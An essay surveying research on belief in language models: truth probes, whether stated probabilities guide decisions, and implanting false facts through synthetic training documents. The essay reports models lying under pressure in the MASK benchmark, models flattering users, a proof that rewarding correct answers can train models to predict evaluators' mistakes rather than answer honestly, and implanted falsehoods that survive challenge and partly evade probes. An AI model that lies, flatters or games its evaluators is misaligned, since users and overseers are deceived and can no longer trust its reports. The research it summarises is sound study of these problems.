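Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking for a language model's beliefs inside the model. A person's choices between bets can reveal what she thinks is likely, but a language model's choices may not, because it cannot collect its winnings and may not want them. However, researchers can see and alter everything that happens inside the model, which they cannot do with a brain.

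The usual tool is a probe, a simple program that learns to extract information from a network's activity. Researchers give the model many sentences they already know to be true or false and record its activity for each. They train the probe to tell the true sentences from the false ones using only the recordings.

A probe that succeeds may still have found something other than belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four requirements for an internal state to count as belief-like, which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

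| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know |
| Coherence | It is consistent across sentences that agree or conflict in meaning, and covers combinations such as "A and B" |
| Uniformity | It works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to write |

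Accuracy concerns truth, and use concerns action. Coherence has more to do with truth than with action, because contradictory beliefs cannot all be true. Uniformity mainly helps researchers, who want a probe trained on sentences about cities to work on sentences about medicine. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs, but they would be very hard to read.

Herrmann and Levinstein give a practical reason even for requiring accuracy, which is that true beliefs should help to explain why language models perform so well. They see no point in calling a model's internal states beliefs if those states misrepresent the truth and the model performs just as well anyway.

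A probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that separated true sentences from false ones very well, but none of their sentences contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, close to chance. A probe could fail this way if it had learned only that "Paris" and "capital of France" often appear together, because it would then classify both "Paris is the capital of France" and its negation as true.

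Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is and that it isn't. However, a probe that detected what most Westerners believe, rather than what is true, could also be fairly coherent, and researchers would not notice the difference until they tested it on a subject that most Westerners are wrong about.

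A probe can also be accurate but fail the requirement of use, because the information it finds might have no effect on what the model writes, like the old map in the robot's memory that its program never reads. Researchers can check this by altering the model's activity and seeing whether its output changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine someone going out in the rain who asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose researchers shift the model's internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. If it still recommends the umbrella, the probe may have found information that the model doesn't use.

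There are no tests like this for most of what models do, because nobody fully understands how they produce their text. A model that aims to deceive people needs true beliefs as much as one that aims to inform them. It might use a true belief to say something false, like the man who sends his enemy across thin ice.

### Whether stated probabilities guide decisions

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought that the behaviour of language models was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. People now ask models to make many more decisions, and researchers have begun to compare those decisions with the models' statements.

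Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models how likely a patient was to have a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, what to do about the same patient. They then tested whether the stated probability could be the belief that guided the decision. They did not assume that the model had any particular preferences, so they would not infer from its caution that it believes the worst, as one would under the behavioural definition with the robot that took the long road.

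One of their tests checks whether a model's decisions contain information that is missing from its stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. It orders scans for 40 patients, of whom 24 are ill, compared with 6 of the other 60. The scanned patients are six times as likely to be ill as the rest, so something in the patients' records must have influenced the model's decisions without affecting the probability it gave.

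A model that chose its probabilities and decisions at random would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues also require a model's decisions to shift in a consistent direction as its stated probability rises. They tried both tests on four kinds of diagnosis. The models' decisions contained information missing from their stated probabilities, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

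In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) use some of a model's responses to each case, rather than any single answer, to infer its degree of belief, a number *z* between 0 and 1. They then check whether *z* predicts the model's other responses. They tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to screen patients for kidney disease, working out which player in a game was secretly the werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each model gave 16 responses to each case, three about probability and 13 about what to do.

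Smolin and Wilder assume that a model becomes more likely to act as *z* rises. If *t* is the value of *z* at which it acts half the time, we can write their assumption as:

> odds of acting = (odds of *z* / odds of *t*)^*β*

The odds of a number *x* are *x*/(1 − *x*). If *t* is 0.2, *β* is 2 and *z* is 1/3, the odds of acting are (0.5/0.25)², or 4 to 1, so the model acts 80% of the time. If *β* were much larger, the model would nearly always act when *z* was above the threshold *t* and hardly ever when it was below.

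For the strongest models, the inferred number put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other responses over 90% as well as all the other evidence combined, measured by improvement over chance. So asking a strong model how likely something is seems to be a good way to find the degree of belief it acts on.

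Smolin and Wilder also tested how models respond to stakes. They might tell a model to act if the probability is above 20%, or that missing a real case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting is a bet that wins four points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. These instructions are equivalent, because the error weighting and the bet both give an action threshold of 1/(4 + 1), or 0.2. Weaker models often needed to be more confident before acting when the choice was described as a bet. The strongest models responded similarly to all three descriptions and came closest to the threshold they were given.

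A belief measured in a language model may belong to a single run rather than to the model as a whole. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and chance affects what they write. Smolin and Wilder had each of two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning came before them. Two copies of one model can therefore start with the same evidence and reach different beliefs.

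These studies show that strong models are consistent, but they reveal less about how models behave in longer tasks. Each "decision" was a reply to one question and did not lead to a real scan. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. If belief is a readiness to act, their results are good evidence that models have beliefs. Someone who thinks a belief must be an internal representation will still want to know what in the model corresponds to *z*.

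### Lying under pressure

The models in these studies had no obvious reason to misreport their beliefs, but Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave models one in *The MASK Benchmark*. They complain that many tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. A model that believes the Great Wall of China was mainly symbolic, and says so, is mistaken but honest.

Their test has 1,500 examples, each about a fact that anyone can check, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no questions they add two related questions. If the answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. They also put the model in a situation that gives it an incentive to say something false, such as writing a press statement. If its statement there contradicts its belief, they count it as a lie. They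 do not count evasive answers or cases where the model has no consistent belief.

Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (correlation −0.60).

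Part of the second correlation could come from how the score works. Ren and colleagues found that larger models have consistent beliefs more often, and a model can lie only where it has a belief. Suppose that out of 100 examples, a small model has a consistent belief in 50 and lies in 20, while a large model has a consistent belief in 90 and lies in 36. Their lie rates are 20% and 36%, although both lie in 40% of the examples where they have a consistent belief.

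It is also debatable whether all these statements are lies. The researchers define lying as saying what one does not believe in order to make someone else believe it, but they design the situation to supply that intention and do not test whether the model has it. A model that drafts a misleading statement for a company may be more like a lawyer who argues that her client is innocent. The lawyer is not reporting her own beliefs, and the judge does not expect her to. This hardly excuses the model if the public believes the company's statement, but the model may be following an instruction rather than pursuing a deception of its own.

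After GPT-4o answered under pressure, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked the model whether its statement was true. In 83.6% of cases, its reply matched their verdict on whether it had lied. This agreement supports their method of identifying beliefs, though both measures rely on the model's answers when it has no incentive to mislead.

### Why rewarding true answers may not produce honest ones

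Developers could try to make a model honest by rewarding correct answers. Friedl and colleagues examine whether this works for questions the developers cannot answer themselves. They distinguish honest answers, which give the model's best guess, from truthful ones, which are correct. They prove that the two coincide for a sufficiently capable and well-informed agent, so rewarding truthful answers seems promising.

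Suppose developers train a model to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct, using a human engineer's verdicts on examples simple enough that the engineer is always right. The model could learn to judge whether the code is correct or to predict whether the engineer would think so. Either policy would get a perfect score in training. But when code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice, a model that predicts the engineer's verdict will label the code correct, even if it has detected the fault.

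Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce such a model even if the evaluator never makes a mistake during training. Their theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The evaluator would make a mistake in some situation outside training.
- Training does not favour one agent over another if both perform as well as possible in the training situations.
- The developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and both understand what each question refers to.
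- The agent is not mistaken about what it directly observes.

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. Suppose the engineer always misses one kind of fault, which appears in 5% of the examples. An honest model that recognises the fault will lose marks on those examples, so it will score lower than a model that always predicts the engineer's verdict.

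The theorem about perfect feedback does not show that dishonesty is likely. Among policies that earn the same reward, real training methods may favour some over others, perhaps because the favoured policies are simpler, and the honest policy might be one of these. The theorem also covers only training that depends on behaviour, so developers could base their feedback on the model's internal activity as well. They would then need a probe that detects what the model believes rather than what an engineer would say.

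### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

One way to test whether a method detects belief is to try to give a model a false belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false claims, including that cakes bake best at 450°F. They compared three ways of implanting the belief, mostly in the model Llama 3.3 70B: stating the claim at the start of a conversation, editing the parts of the network associated with the fact, and training the model further on 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true. Another language model wrote these documents in the style of textbooks, news articles and academic papers.

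The researchers first tested whether the model would apply the false claim without a reminder. For the claim about cakes, they asked it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens may wear out sooner. Next they tested whether the model would keep the claim when challenged. In one test, they told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second language model argued against the claim over four turns. Finally, they used probes to compare the model's internal activity for the claim with its activity for true sentences.

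Editing the network worked badly. When the researchers instead told the model the claim at the start, the model used it in related tasks, and ordinary truth probes usually classified the claim as true. But the model often abandoned the claim when the researchers challenged it. The lawyer treats her client's innocence in the same way, so a probe may fail to distinguish belief from acceptance.

Training on documents usually produced something much closer to belief. The model used the claim in new tasks and defended it in arguments. In a related experiment, giving a different model more time to reason made almost no difference. At one point, that model identified 350°F as common advice for cakes, considered it, and still chose 450°F.

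The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. We cannot simply say that this model believes the law or that it doesn't. It resembles the person in Schwitzgebel's example, whose behaviour doesn't match what they sincerely say.

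Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes on a smaller model to find any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements. These probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed the most plausible of those that the model had learned from documents. Detecting a falsehood does not show that the model disbelieves it, because the probes may have picked up on traces of the invented documents' style. Those documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

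### Predicting words and playing a part

Some critics think that language models have no beliefs for these tests to find. Murray Shanahan argues that a bare language model does not really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Herrmann and Levinstein, who quote him, reply that what a system does is a separate question from how it does it. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, yet humans keep track of the truth about many things, partly because this helped them survive. Similarly, a model might keep track of the truth because this helps it predict text.

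This reply shows only that predicting words is compatible with having beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein claim no more. A model also has to predict the words of liars, novelists and people who are wrong. If we ask it to answer as a medieval physician, it may say that fevers come from an excess of blood, and nobody would conclude that it believes this. A sceptic can say that the model is always playing a character, even when it answers as the helpful assistant, so its answers are evidence about the character and not about any beliefs of its own.

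But playing a part usually requires information that the character lacks. An actor who plays a man walking into a trap has to know where the trapdoor is. GPT-4o often disowned its false statements when Ren and colleagues questioned it outside the situation that had prompted them, as an actor might after a play. The sceptic can answer that the model had only switched to a more candid character. This is hard to refute from the model's answers alone, because any answer could belong to some character.

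A language model's beliefs might belong to the model itself, to one conversation with it, or to the model in a particular role. Smolin and Wilder suggest measuring how far the answers of these candidates agree. If a model gives the same oven temperature for a cake as an assistant, as a grumpy chef and as the author of an oven program, the character explains very little of the answer. If the temperature changes with each character, we should attribute the belief to the character, if to anything.

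The sceptic might also accept all this and object only to the word "belief". *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, by the philosopher Winnie Ma and the machine learning scientist Vincent Valton, suggests that we would lose little by speaking of "belief-like states" instead. That seems right for most practical purposes, since an oven set to 450°F will burn the cake whatever we call the state that led the model to choose that temperature.

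### Judging by truth, action and trust

The model trained to bake cakes at 450°F has a bad belief by the standard of truth. Degrees of belief are usually tested for calibration. A model is well calibrated if the things it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. But if 15% of patients have kidney disease, a model that gives every patient a 15% chance is perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide whom to screen. The model also needs to give higher probabilities to the patients who are ill, which measures like the Brier score reward.

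The cake model does rather well by the standard of action. It gives 450°F as the baking temperature, sets the oven to 450°F and plans a bakery around that figure, so anyone who knows its belief can predict its behaviour. The model with the odd law of gravity does worse, because it relies on the law in one task and rejects it in another. A good belief by this standard also responds properly to stakes. A model can recommend a test for kidney disease while still reporting that the patient is probably healthy, just as the forager leaves a mushroom that is probably edible.

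The cake model seems less at fault given the source of its belief. It learned from 40,000 documents that all agreed with each other, and it had no way to check them against real baking. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers control a model's evidence and could trick it into having terrible beliefs. They considered requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable rather than true, but decided that this would be too hard to test. Whether a belief was reasonable still matters for deciding what went wrong.

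None of these researchers mentions *pistis*, but the model is much like Plato's flute-maker, whose belief is only as reliable as the flute-player he listens to. In Nguyen's terms, it also trusts unquestioningly, at least while it is learning, because training on a document changes it without any check that the document is reliable. The people who chose the documents are therefore mainly to blame for the burnt cake.

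However, the same method was less effective for claims that contradicted most of what the model had already learned, so models may have some protection against unreliable sources. Slocum and colleagues mention earlier evidence that, when training documents disagree, models favour claims that appear more often or come from sources that look trustworthy. Neither is a reliable sign of truth, since people can repeat a falsehood many times or print it in the style of a textbook.

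Users are another source. Ren and colleagues cite tests from 2022 in which language models changed their answers to suit different audiences. Whether this is misplaced trust depends partly on whether the models' actions changed too. If a user insists that cakes bake at 450°F, a model might agree in its reply but still write an oven program that uses 350°F. It has then flattered the user without believing him. If it also changes the program, it has trusted him, which would be sensible if he were a baker with an unusual oven but foolish if he had given no reason.

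Well-placed trust can still lead to a false belief. Friedl and colleagues also describe a referee who trusts his linesmen, who are right 99% of the time. One day they wrongly tell him that a player is offside, and he believes them and makes the wrong call. He would still be a worse referee if he stopped listening to them. Similarly, a model that relies on a good medical database will sometimes be wrong, but one mistaken diagnosis is not a reason for it to ignore the database.

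Ma and Valton think we should also judge artificial beliefs morally. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to commit another crime. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a score of 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man who had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third. To judge whether such scores are true, we would need to know how often people with each score reoffend, since one person's later conduct is weak evidence. We would judge them by trust if we asked whether the program should use facts such as whether a defendant's relatives have been imprisoned or how many of her acquaintances take drugs.

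The standard of action becomes important if a judge adopts the score and gives Borden a longer sentence. But some philosophers think that people can wrong each other just by what they believe, and Ma and Valton ask whether a program could wrong someone in the same way. One thinks that COMPAS wronged Borden simply by producing the score, but the other does not find this intuitive if nobody learned of the score or acted on it.
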